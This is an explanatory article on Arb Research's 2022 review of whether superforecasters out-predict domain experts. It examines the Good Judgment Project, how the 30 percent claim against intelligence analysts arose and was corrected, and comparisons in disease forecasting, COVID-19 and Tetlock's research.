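# Do superforecasters beat domain experts? Arb Research's 2022 evidence review

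## What the review asked and what it concluded

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of an uncertain event by reasoning about it rather than running a statistical model. A forecaster might, for example, give a 15 percent chance that a ceasefire collapses before June. Some people do this much better than others across many subjects, and since the early 2010s psychologists have called the best of them superforecasters. A stronger belief developed alongside the term, that these skilled amateurs predict events better than the people who study those events for a living. In March 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who had founded the consultancy Arb Research the year before, reviewed the evidence for this belief. They posted their review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

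Whether superforecasters beat experts, and by how much, matters to anyone who has to decide whose forecasts to use. A health ministry that wants to know how many hospital beds it will need in January can ask epidemiologists, or it can ask generalists with good track records who read up on the disease last week. If the generalists forecast better, the ministry should use their numbers and rely on the epidemiologists to explain how the virus spreads. If it does this and the epidemiologists are in fact the better forecasters, it gets worse numbers. Leech and Yagudin returned to the subject in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), where they pointed out that anyone can check a forecaster's past scores, while an expert's skill at prediction is hard to judge from outside. A policymaker may therefore be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert.

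### The tournament behind the term

Superforecasters came out of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting competition run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme sought techniques that "elicit, weight, and combine the judgments of many intelligence analysts" (IARPA, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*). IARPA paid five research groups to forecast hundreds of events of the sort analysts deal with, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or a widening gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The groups could use any method, and the most accurate group won. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won in all four years.

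GJP's forecasters were volunteers, but they weren't representative of the public. They needed a bachelor's degree, and before the tournament they completed about two hours of psychological and political-knowledge tests and an hour of training. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that each season GJP named the top 2 percent of each experimental group superforecasters and invited them back for the next season, at first to work together in teams. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that roughly 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, more than luck alone would produce.

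Accuracy here means the Brier score, the squared distance between a stated probability and what happened. Lower is better. GJP added up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so its scores run from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong). A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time averages 0.32, which Kokotajlo places around the middle of the GJP field. The best superforecaster in the second year scored 0.14. When researchers in this field write that one group beat another by 30 percent, they generally mean that its Brier score was 30 percent lower, not that it was right 30 percent more often.

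GJP also tried two systems for combining thousands of opinions into one probability per question. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event, and the price serves as the group's probability. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens trades at $0.60, the group's probability is 60 percent. In a prediction poll (Leech and Yagudin write "prediction pool"), people state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them.

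Researchers call this combining step aggregation, and the formula can be a simple average. GJP's full version also dropped stale forecasts and gave extra weight to people with good records. In one season, the most accurate member of the ordinary teams counted about 16 times as much as the median member. GJP then extremized the result, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1, because people often hold different pieces of evidence. If ten forecasters each arrive at 70 percent from a different clue, the clues together justify more than 70 percent, but the average is still 70. GJP's extremizing formula turned a combined forecast *p* into pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With *a* at 1.5, the value for ordinary teams in the last season, 70 percent becomes 78 percent.

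### One belief, several claims

Leech and Yagudin split the popular belief into parts.

- *Forecasters beat the public.* They put 99 percent confidence on this and called it almost trivial, since people who take up forecasting follow current affairs more closely than most and would win on effort alone.
- *Forecasters beat simple statistical models.* Here they put 95 percent. The claim is less obvious than it sounds, because in Tetlock's earlier research, published in 2005, the models still did better than the people.
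- *Forecasters beat experts.* This is the claim that draws people to superforecasting, and the authors gave it no overall figure. A domain expert, for this purpose, is someone with professional or academic knowledge of the subject, whether or not that person has ever practised forecasting.

Arb Research then divided the claim about experts into three versions. The first compares forecasters with experts who hold classified information, in practice intelligence analysts. It tests whether forecasting skill and public news can make up for not seeing that information, and it is relevant to expertise only to the extent that the analysts were answering questions in their own field. The other two versions differ in how the researcher combines the forecasters' answers. One uses a simple average, and the other uses a weighted and adjusted aggregate of the kind the Good Judgment Project built.

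That last difference can decide which group wins. Suppose five forecasters estimate the probability that a government will fall this year. Two with excellent records say 90 percent, and the others say 50, 50 and 40. A panel of experts says 75 percent. The weighted aggregate in the table counts each of the two strong forecasters four times and then extremizes the result using GJP's parameter of 1.5.

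| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if the government falls | Brier score if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, plain average | 64% | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Experts, as stated | 75% | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| Forecasters, weighted and extremized | 87% | 0.03 | 1.52 |
| Experts, extremized the same way | 84% | 0.05 | 1.41 |

If the government falls, the same five people lose to the experts on the plain average and beat them on the weighted one. Most of the winning margin also disappears once the experts' number goes through the same extremizing step. So a researcher who gives one side the better formula and the other side a worse one has measured people and arithmetic together. (If the government survives, the order reverses, which is why these comparisons need many questions.)

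GJP's own data show the same reversal in a comparison without experts. In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and co-authors randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to prediction polls, over 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But after the researchers applied their statistical algorithms to the polls, the polls in which people worked in teams were more accurate than the market, as Atanasov explained in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

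In GJP's last season, choosing the right forecasters mattered more than how their forecasts were combined. Atanasov and colleagues found that a plain average of superforecasters' forecasts had a Brier score 15 percent lower than the fully weighted aggregate from three times as many ordinary forecasters. But the ordinary forecasters were other GJP volunteers, so the result supports selecting people on their record but doesn't show whether a group of experts selected the same way would do as well.

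### How Leech and Yagudin worked

Arb Research started with a short list that others had supplied: GJP's papers, studies by the researcher Tom McAndrew, and a project by the forecasting company Hypermind with Johns Hopkins University. It then searched Google Scholar for terms such as "superforecasters" and "wisdom of crowds" combined with "experts" and "comparison", and followed up references and other papers by the same researchers. A search for studies funded through ACE returned nothing, although GJP's members had published a good deal from the tournament. A database of prediction markets was more useful, leading to research on Hollywood SX, a market on films, and FantasySCOTUS, where people predict US Supreme Court rulings. Arb also looked into common subjects of betting, including sports, elections and the Oscars.

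The review set aside Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which many readers would expect to be central. Yagudin explained that nobody had yet identified any skilled amateurs when Tetlock collected the data. Leech later went back to the book and noticed that the "dilettantes" in its main experiment were PhD-level experts forecasting outside their own area. He and others had remembered them as generalists.

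The review took 2.1 person-weeks, or about ten working days. That is enough time to find and read the main studies, but not to conduct a systematic review with fixed inclusion rules or reanalyse the studies' data. Arb said it lacked the time for a reanalysis and hoped somebody would do one.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the work. It has also supported forecasting since 2015, through grants for Tetlock's research and to platforms including Hypermind, whose project was on the starting list. Yagudin also had a stake, as a co-leader of the forecasting group Samotsvety. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* records first places in 2020 and 2021 on the tournament platform CSET-Foretell, with Yagudin on the winning team. The review mentions that team's success in a footnote. The review's verdict went against forecasters, the side these connections would be expected to favour,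 so the connections are less of a worry than they would be in a favourable review.

### The verdict

Leech and Yagudin concluded that the evidence did not establish that forecasters beat experts, a weaker claim than that forecasters do no better. Few studies had made the comparison, and in most of those the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast. The best study, on disease, found forecasters and health professionals about equal. They thought the forecasters' well-known 30 percent advantage over intelligence analysts was partly due to the aggregation formula. In the same data, the plain average of the forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the analysts. Only one study, which was unpublished, had compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3 percent. They also guessed that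 becoming a top forecaster may not be very hard for an expert with some training and the will to forecast regularly, and that for complex subjects such as machine learning it might be better to recruit practitioners who like forecasting. They described their conclusions as pessimistic-looking but "mostly pretty uncertain".

A year later, Arb's reviewers were slightly more favorable to forecasters. They wrote in their Institute for Progress essay that their confidence in the forecaster advantage had fallen, but that they saw good reason to suspect the best forecasters had an edge of 10 percent or more over experts with no training in probabilistic forecasting. They said the research offered little evidence on whether the best forecasters beat the best experts.

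### Weak points in the review

The confidence levels, including the 99 and 95 percent, are the authors' own judgments rather than calculations, and a reader with different starting assumptions could reasonably pick other numbers. The authors stated their assumptions: common sense inclined them towards experts, Tetlock's work made them doubt experts on politics in particular, and first-hand experience had persuaded them that superforecasting is real. The low figures are easier to misread than the high ones, because they belong to claims that are listed as conclusions but that the authors think are more likely wrong than right. The authors give 33 percent to the guess that the bar for top forecasters is low, and 40 percent to the one about machine-learning practitioners.

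Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of GJP, objected in the comments that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters. He was right that much of the evidence does not directly test the popular claim about them. Many of the studies cover people whom other platforms had picked as skilled, or the users of a market, so their results, good or bad, may not apply to the top 2 percent of GJP.

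The evidence is also awkward to inspect. The review's main product, a table comparing the studies, is in a separate Google document because the forum could not display it properly. The post itself contains the conclusions, the search method and a few paragraphs on AI, but little that connects particular studies to particular conclusions.

Stephen Clare, who otherwise welcomed the review as a useful correction, complained that he could not tell which studies had most shaped the conclusions. He also noted that the section then headed "Summary" was not a summary, because its conclusions appeared nowhere else. Leech renamed the section. Yagudin said they might edit it, and explained that the point about intelligence analysts rested mostly on their reading of one paper, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, and on an appendix comparing markets with polls. He did not say what the other conclusions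 rested on, so readers still have to work out from the table how much each of the remaining studies counted.

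## The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent

The 30 percent figure is older than the Goldstein paper that people now cite for it. In *More Chatter Than Needed*, a Washington Post column published on 1 November 2013, David Ignatius argued that the National Security Agency was collecting far more than it could make sense of. As part of his argument, he reported that GJP's top forecasters had "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who had access to secret intercepts. He credited the finding to "a participant in the project" and cited no document. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a 2021 white paper on government forecasting, said in the comments on Leech and Yagudin's review that someone had leaked the information to Ignatius and that the intelligence agencies never denied the claim.

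The wording shifted as others repeated it. By April 2014, New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) was describing teams of superforecasters as reportedly 30 percent better than intelligence officers, with no mention of an average. Then Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) wrote in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that Goldstein's team had found that superforecasters outperformed US analysts by roughly 30 percent on the same questions. Tetlock was a co-author, so the claim now had an academic citation from the people who had coined the term. But the citation was wrong, because Goldstein's team had not tested superforecasters separately. Tetlock had been more careful in a remark that Kokotajlo quotes, where he said that GJP had beaten "a prediction market inside the intelligence community" by 25 or 30 percent.

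Nobody has established which data Ignatius's source was looking at. Goldstein's questions ran from August 2013 to May 2014, and fewer than 20 percent of them had closed when Ignatius's column came out, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two Good Judgment Inc. executives who responded to the Arb review. They wondered whether Ignatius had seen results from the previous season, but said they didn't know. There may be a second, unpublished comparison, but outsiders can only discuss Goldstein's.

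### What Goldstein's team compared

The analysts' forecasts came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which opened in 2010 on the US government's classified network. Its users traded points rather than money, to avoid conflicts of interest. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) that 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020.

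Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and three co-authors compared this market with GJP on 139 questions. They calculated each side's Brier error for every day a question was open, then averaged over the days and then over the questions. The ICPM averaged about 0.23 and GJP's best method about 0.15, which is 34.7 percent lower. Slides by Goldstein (2016) in *HFC Proposers' Day*, a briefing for a later forecasting programme, equate a score of 0.15 with an average probability of about 72 percent on events that happen and 28 percent on events that don't. By the same arithmetic, 0.23 corresponds to about 66 and 34 percent. The difference between the two scores is therefore equivalent to moving a typical forecast six or seven percentage points towards the right answer.

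GJP's best method was a formula called All Surveys Logit ("surveys" was GJP's name for its prediction polls). It takes the most recent forecasts from a selection of poll participants and weights each one by the person's past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. It then extremizes the combined forecast, using a coefficient tuned for accuracy. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and the extremizing formula given earlier is the same as multiplying the logit by *a*.

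Goldstein's team chose All Surveys Logit after the results were in, as the most accurate of about twenty GJP methods. Choosing this way overstates the method's advantage, because some of its lead will be luck. The team answered that several other GJP methods came within 2 percent of it. That is a good answer to the worry about luck, since 2 percent is tiny beside the 35 percent gap. But it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the forecasters' skill and how much from the formula. The study's other results are more useful for that.

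| How GJP combined its forecasters | Error compared with the ICPM |
|---|---|
| All Surveys Logit | 34.7% lower |
| GJP's own prediction market | About 10% lower, not statistically significant |
| Plain average | Notably higher |

GJP's volunteers beat the analysts' market, roughly tie with it or lose to it, depending on the row of the table. In their Institute for Progress essay, Leech and Yagudin treat the 10 percent figure as the fair comparison because it compares two markets. Both markets also used an automated market maker, which always quotes a price, so nobody has to wait for a trading partner. This supports the comparison, because market design can affect accuracy. In an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found markets of this kind more accurate than ones where traders had to find each other.

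The 10 percent difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the two groups were equal, because 139 questions may be too few to detect a modest difference. When asked in the comments for the true gap between forecasters and analysts, Leech wrote "0%??", and that uncertainty is warranted.

### What a formula can do on its own

An invented example shows how far extremizing can move a score. Suppose a crowd says 70 percent on a set of events, and 90 percent of them happen. Its expected squared error is

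0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.130.

(This counts the error on the event only. GJP's 0-to-2 score is double, and the percentage changes are the same.) Now extremize the 70 percent with an *a* of 2.5:

0.7²·⁵ / (0.7²·⁵ + 0.3²·⁵) ≈ 0.89.

The expected error drops by about 31 percent, to about 0.090. That is about the size of the claimed gap between superforecasters and intelligence analysts, even though nobody in the crowd has learned anything or changed their mind. With GJP's milder exponent of 1.5, the error still falls by about 20 percent.

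But extremizing helps only when the crowd is too cautious. If the crowd says 70 percent and 70 percent of the events happen, its expected error is 0.210, and pushing the forecast to 89 percent raises the error to about 0.247.

There is some reason to doubt that extremizing alone would have made the analysts' market, the ICPM, much more accurate. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) checked the ICPM's prices on 99 questions. Events priced at around 30 percent happened 11 percent of the time, so extremizing would have improved those prices by lowering them. But events priced at around 70 percent happened only 27 percent of the time, and extremizing would have made those prices worse by raising them. Applying an exponent of 1.5 to the midpoint of each of the study's five probability bands leaves the average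 squared error almost unchanged, at about 0.14. This is a rough check on a different set of questions, which Stastny and Lehner thought unusually hard.

The weighting may matter more. In a market, people who feel sure stake more and move the price more, whatever their record. All Surveys Logit instead gave more influence to people who had been right before. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* provides the cleanest test of whether markets waste information. In this experiment, people had to state their own probability for a geopolitical event before each trade. When the researchers combined these probabilities using aggregation algorithms, the result was at least as accurate as the market price, although both came from the same people at the same moments. Combining the stated probabilities with the prices was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone, so the traders had information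 that the prices didn't reflect.

Yagudin argues against the 30 percent claim by comparing forecasting methods. GJP's market and the All Surveys Logit formula drew on roughly the same pool of people, but the formula did much better. GJP's market was only slightly ahead of the ICPM, the analysts' market. Polling the analysts and applying the formula to their answers should therefore have narrowed the gap considerably. That reading of the table seems right to me, but nobody ran the experiment, and Yagudin conceded that the evidence supported no more than "likely partly".

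### The correction of March 2022

The review originally said that Goldstein's team had shown superforecasters outperforming the intelligence community. The day after publication, a commenter named Tim Oliver objected that All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary GJP forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin defended the wording by quoting the 2017 paper by Mellers and her co-authors, because he thought their reading of their own project was more authoritative. He also argued that a formula that weights people by past performance must perform at least as well as superforecasters.

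Oliver asked whether Yagudin had checked with anyone at Good Judgment. Arb emailed the company and changed the text to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". On 14 March Yagudin reported that Good Judgment had confirmed Oliver's point that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. He added that he now knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the ICPM. Good Judgment had made the same mistake on its website, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledged that the company's imprecise language had added to the confusion.

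The correction is not entirely unfavorable to superforecasters, because if a mostly ordinary crowd could beat the ICPM with a good formula, an elite crowd might have beaten it by more. It is also unclear how ordinary the crowd was, since a few dozen people with excellent records could have had an influence far out of proportion to their number.

Good Judgment's best reply relies on an indirect comparison. In the following season, GJP ran a prediction market for superforecasters only, and the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the ICPM by 34.7 percent the year before. If both results carry over, superforecasters trading in a market would beat analysts trading in a market by about a third, and the special formula would no longer explain the difference. Tetlock's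 remark suggests a similar figure, since he put the superforecasters' lead over GJP's own market at about 25 or 30 percent, and GJP's market performed about as well as the ICPM.

This is a better argument than the original claim, but each step is weak. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish equality. The questions changed between seasons, and Good Judgment offered no ICPM scores for the second one. The larger problem is that GJP had picked its superforecasters from thousands of people based on their scores, while the ICPM included whoever chose to trade. A matching test would give the top 2 percent of ICPM traders, at most about 86 people, their own market. Without that test, the argument supports the claim that selected outsiders beat unselected insiders, which would be useful to know but would be weak evidence about expertise.

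### Pay, secrecy and who was trading

Goldstein's team offered several explanations for the gap besides the formula. GJP paid its forecasters a little. Oliver mentioned $150 in Amazon gift cards for twelve months' work. Analysts may also have trusted classified information too much. Ruhl pointed to experiments in which people gave more weight to information because it was secret. A classified market can also admit only people with clearances, so it tends to have too few trades for prices to respond well to news.

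Pay, secrecy and thin trading would also have held back the ICPM against GJP's own market, if GJP paid its traders as it paid its poll forecasters. But GJP's market led by only about 10 percent, so these factors probably can't explain most of the 35 percent gap, unless the analysts had an offsetting advantage, such as useful secret information. Nobody has separated these effects.

More fundamentally, Ruhl doubted whether the ICPM measured expert opinion at all. Intelligence analysts specialise, but the questions covered the whole world, so a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the ruble. Users chose their own questions, so some may have kept to their fields, but others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. One former analyst told Samotin and colleagues that he had seen it as a place for "people who were bored". Another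 interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited its forecasts. Beating the ICPM therefore doesn't show that superforecasters beat the assessments that analysts wrote for policymakers.

The scoring rule also had a flaw, which Leech and Yagudin mention in a footnote. Many questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and these closed early if it did. Suppose a question can stay open for 100 days, and the event has a 10 percent chance of happening on day 10 and no chance on any other day. The first ten days make up the whole score if the event happens, but only a tenth of it if it doesn't. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by answering about 53 percent during those ten days, even though the true probability is 10 percent. GJP rewarded its poll forecasters under this rule, while both markets used a different one, so the flaw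 could have favoured All Surveys Logit. It could also have favoured the plain average, which still lost. The comparison between the two markets avoids the problem.

### The ICPM against the experts' reports

GJP's win over the ICPM might still imply a win over specialists if the ICPM was more accurate than specialists' reports. Stastny and Lehner tested whether it was. They took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Each report was the consensus of several analysts whom colleagues considered among the most expert on the topic. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers, Stastny and Lehner asked five other experienced analysts to read them and state the probability that each report implied. They also posted the same questions on the ICPM.

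The market's probabilities had an average absolute error (not a Brier score) of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports, a gap of 0.114. The market had fresher news, since the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But if news explained the market's lead, one would expect the lead to grow with the delay, and it was smallest where the delay was longest. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for current events, the error fell only to 0.394.

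The weak point in the comparison is its reliance on readers to estimate the probabilities that the intelligence reports implied. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argued that these estimates partly reflected the readers' own opinions. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before reading the report, and the personal and inferred forecasts correlated at 0.52. Mandel also found that the readers' personal forecasts, made alone, were about as accurate as the market, with a Brier score of 0.194 compared with the market's 0.188. After reading the reports, they scored 0.150, slightly better than the market, but the difference was not statistically significant.

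Stastny and Lehner replied that two sets of forecasts about the same events will correlate even if nobody is biased. The better test is whether a reader's inferred forecasts match that reader's own opinions more closely than another reader's. The average correlation was 0.43 with the reader's own opinions and 0.26 with another reader's, which they took to mean that personal opinion explained roughly 12 percent of the variation. They also argued that it is fair to judge a report by what its readers understand.

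The reply deals well with the correlation, but not with the finding that analysts working alone did as well as the market. Scoring reports by the probabilities readers infer from them also changes what the study measures. A specialist who privately thinks an event has a 5 percent chance, but writes that it cannot be ruled out, will score badly if a reader takes that to mean 40 percent.

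## Comparisons in public health, politics and other fields

ICPM users may often have been guessing about subjects outside their fields. A contest on infectious disease came closer to testing expertise, because health professionals and skilled forecasters answered the same health questions on the same website. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran it with Hypermind from January 2019 to March 2020. Leech and Yagudin rated the resulting paper, *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), the best study they found.

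### The disease-forecasting contest

The 562 volunteers forecast 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many US states would report high levels of flu-like illness. The organisers recruited health professionals through newsletters and professional networks. Hypermind invited forecasters it had vetted over several years on its market for geopolitical and business events. Public-health professionals made up 54 percent of the participants, and another 15 percent worked in other health fields. Of the 132 vetted Hypermind forecasters, only 11 had any health background.

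Seven of the top ten participants had a health background and five were vetted Hypermind forecasters. Two belonged to both groups, including the winner, a public-health professional. Because the groups differed in size, rates are more informative than counts. About 1 in 40 of the Hypermind forecasters without a health background made the top ten, compared with about 1 in 75 of the health professionals whom Hypermind hadn't vetted and two of the 11 people with both qualifications. But ten places are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the contest gave points for each day a forecast beat the median, which favoured people who answered many questions.

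Sell and colleagues scored individuals and crowds on the 54 questions that opened after Hypermind's forecasters were invited.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every possible answer | 0.465 |
| Median participant | 0.465 |
| Plain average of all participants | 0.331 |
| Plain average of the most recent 30 percent of forecasts | 0.276 |
| Full aggregate, weighted and extremized | 0.245 |

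The median participant did no better than chance, although most participants worked in health. Only six beat the plain average, and nobody beat the full aggregate.

These figures combine the forecasters and the experts. In an unpublished extension that separated the two groups, the forecasters did about 3 percent better. Leech and Yagudin add in their Institute for Progress essay that experts who were also experienced forecasters did best of all. The 3 percent gap is much smaller than the effect of the aggregation formula, which lowered the combined crowd's error by 26 percent compared with a plain average. If the two groups' forecasts were combined using even slightly different formulas, that alone could explain the gap.

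The experts in this contest had answered a newsletter's appeal to compete for a $599 prize, so they probably enjoyed estimating probabilities more than most of their colleagues do. Leech and Yagudin concluded that the 3 percent might understate the forecasters' advantage over ordinary experts. There is also a bias in the other direction, because Hypermind had picked its forecasters for their skill and nobody had done the same for the health professionals. The first bias matters more to a ministry that consults whichever epidemiologists it already employs, and the second matters more if the ministry can test its epidemiologists and keep the best.

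The website also let health professionals and forecasters borrow from each other. After making a first forecast on a question, participants could see the average of the most recent 30 percent of forecasts. They could also read each other's reasoning in a forum. If the two groups had worked separately, they might have differed by more than 3 percent.

### Epidemiologists and Metaculus users on COVID-19

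Comparisons from the pandemic were more lopsided but relied on much less data. In a March 2020 survey, 18 experts predicted how many confirmed cases the United States would have by a date later that month. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* reports that their average estimate was about 20,000, while the actual number was 122,653. Only three of the 18 gave an 80 percent range that included the actual number. The experts missed badly, but this was one question, and a single surprise can throw off everyone's forecasts at once. The survey also doesn't allow a direct comparison with Metaculus, a public forecasting website, because its users had not answered the same question.

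From the tenth weekly survey onwards, the experts and Metaculus users answered some of the same questions. Metaculus published its own comparison after a handful of these had resolved. On four questions that asked for probabilities, the experts' average Brier score was 0.66 and the Metaculus users' was 0.30. On four that asked for a number, the experts' median forecast was off by about 26 percent on average and the Metaculus median by about 11 percent.

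In the first shared survey, the experts' forecasts were closer than those of Metaculus users for deaths in the United States (off by 3.6 percent, compared with 12.2 percent) and in Illinois. The experts also scored better on a question about US case counts that Metaculus later discarded as ambiguous because users disagreed about which day's figure would count. Metaculus users did better on all four scored questions from later surveys. Restoring the ambiguous question would narrow the gap in average Brier scores to 0.68 for the experts and 0.46 for Metaculus.

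The difference in percentage errors is less reliable because most of it comes from one question, about new daily cases in Georgia, where the experts missed by 58 percent and Metaculus users by 6.5 percent. Without that question, the average error is about 15 percent for the experts and 13 percent for Metaculus users. All of these questions also concerned one epidemic over a few weeks, so a single wrong assumption about testing or reporting could have caused errors in several answers.

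A common defence of the epidemiologists is that case counts depend on government policy, which they don't study. That defence works better for forecasts months ahead than a week ahead. People take days to develop symptoms and get tested, so next week's count depends mostly on how many are already infected, and estimating that is an epidemiologist's job.

The University of Cambridge's *How accurate were early expert predictions on COVID-19* (2021) reports that epidemiologists and statisticians made far more accurate predictions than laypeople, although both groups badly underestimated the pandemic. Metaculus users don't represent the general public, because they are a self-selected group who forecast as a hobby, but they aren't superforecasters either, since anyone can join.

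### Tetlock's "dilettantes"

Many people trace the belief that amateurs match experts to Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the 2005 book that Leech and Yagudin set aside. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the book's experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. They barely beat a rule that gave three possible outcomes equal probability, and they did no better inside their field than outside it.

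People misread this comparison because they forget that the book's "dilettantes" were themselves experts. Leech blamed the confusion on the book's failure to define the word until its last appendix. Even the publisher's description of the 2017 edition refers to "well-informed laity". Berkeley undergraduates, the group in the book much closer to ordinary amateurs, did far worse than the experts. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that, among highly trained people, specialising in the country or topic at hand added little accuracy. A year after correcting the misreading, Leech and Yagudin repeated it at the start of their Institute for Progress essay, citing the dilettantes as a case of nonexperts matching experts.

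Even the narrower claim doesn't hold for every subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that could only be fully scored in 2022. One set covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 or 25 years, and another covered which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, 40 percent lower than the other participants' 0.057. (These scores run from 0 to 1, half the range of GJP's.) On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, not a significant difference.

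The nuclear study gives the clearest result in favor of specialists among these studies, but it had very few participants. Nuclear specialists made up four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the result depends heavily on who predicted those three changes. Tetlock and colleagues list the small samples and rushed answers among the study's faults, and present the study as a reason for further work. It also doesn't show whether superforecasters beat specialists, because nobody had picked the non-specialists for their accuracy.

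### What a fair comparison needs

Both groups should answer the same questions on the same dates, since even a few extra days of news can determine whose forecast is more accurate. They should also be able to update their forecasts equally often.

The crowds should be of similar size, although this matters much less once both are large. Suppose forecasters' errors are independent and typically about 20 percentage points. A single forecaster's error adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error. Averaging *n* forecasters cuts that to 0.04/*n*, which is 0.004 for ten people and 0.0004 for a hundred. Real forecasters share some of their mistakes, so the benefit of adding more levels off sooner. Averaging ten people still gives a large advantage over one person, but a crowd of 300 has almost no advantage over a crowd of 130.

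Blackman's *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog*, a comparison on US Supreme Court rulings, fails badly on this point. It compared the combined predictions of about 10,000 members of a prediction game with those of one legal expert. The crowd got 11 of 14 cases right and the expert got nine. The margin is small, and the crowd had the benefit of averaging. According to Leech and Yagudin, the Court has historically overturned about 70 percent of the rulings it reviews, so predicting "reversed" every time would get about ten right on average.

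Studies should use the same formula to combine each crowd's forecasts, whatever the size of the crowds, for the reasons the ICPM comparison showed. Both groups must also be trying to be accurate. An expert who is protecting a reputation or wants to warn the public may have good reason to give a number that scores badly.

The condition that studies most often miss is comparing the best of one group with the best of the other. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academics and non-experts to predict the results of an experiment. As a group, the academics were more accurate. But when DellaVigna and Pope used effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to select the most promising non-experts, that group beat the academics on new predictions. A researcher could therefore get either answer from the same participants, depending on whether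 the non-experts were selected first.

| Comparison | Same questions and dates | Similar crowds, same formula | Accuracy as both groups' goal | Best of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease contest, unpublished extension | Same questions; people joined and updated at different times | Both crowds large; formula unclear | Yes, with prizes | No, only the forecasters were vetted |
| COVID-19 surveys | Yes, in weekly rounds | Unclear | Unclear for the experts | No |
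| Supreme Court rulings | Same cases; dates unclear | No, about 10,000 people against one | Unclear | No |
| Tetlock's 2005 experts, inside and outside their fields | Broadly yes | Individual scores, so crowd size matters little | Yes, but with little at stake | No |
| Nuclear weapons and borders | Yes | Average individual scores, so crowd size matters little | Yes, but with quick answers | No |

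The disease contest comes closest to a fair comparison. Its organizers could fix most of its flaws by holding a qualifying season for the health professionals, keeping the most accurate, and then having the two groups forecast separately.

### What the skill consists of

Leech and Yagudin's guess that the bar for top forecasters may be low fits some of the contest's results. Five health professionals whom Hypermind had never vetted finished in the top ten alongside people it had watched for years. But those five came from a field of nearly 400, and the median participant did no better than chance. Some experts can evidently reach the top quickly, but the results don't show that most could with a little training. Skill also varies widely among people labelled "top forecasters". Leech and Yagudin report that Yagudin's CSET-Foretell team finished with a relative Brier score four times better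 than that of the platform's official "top forecaster" team.

David Manheim, himself a superforecaster, thinks superforecasting is less special than the name suggests. Leech summarised his view as "intelligence + open-mindedness + giving a damn". In the LessWrong discussion *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, Manheim argued that the biggest difference between the best forecasters and the rest was how often they updated. He compared the contest to a pay-to-win video game, in which players need to be good to get near the top, but the winners are those willing to spend the most. Under GJP's daily scoring, someone who checked the news and moved to near-certainty a couple of days before a question closed got a noticeably better score. Many of the poor performers had stopped forecasting and left their old forecasts in place.

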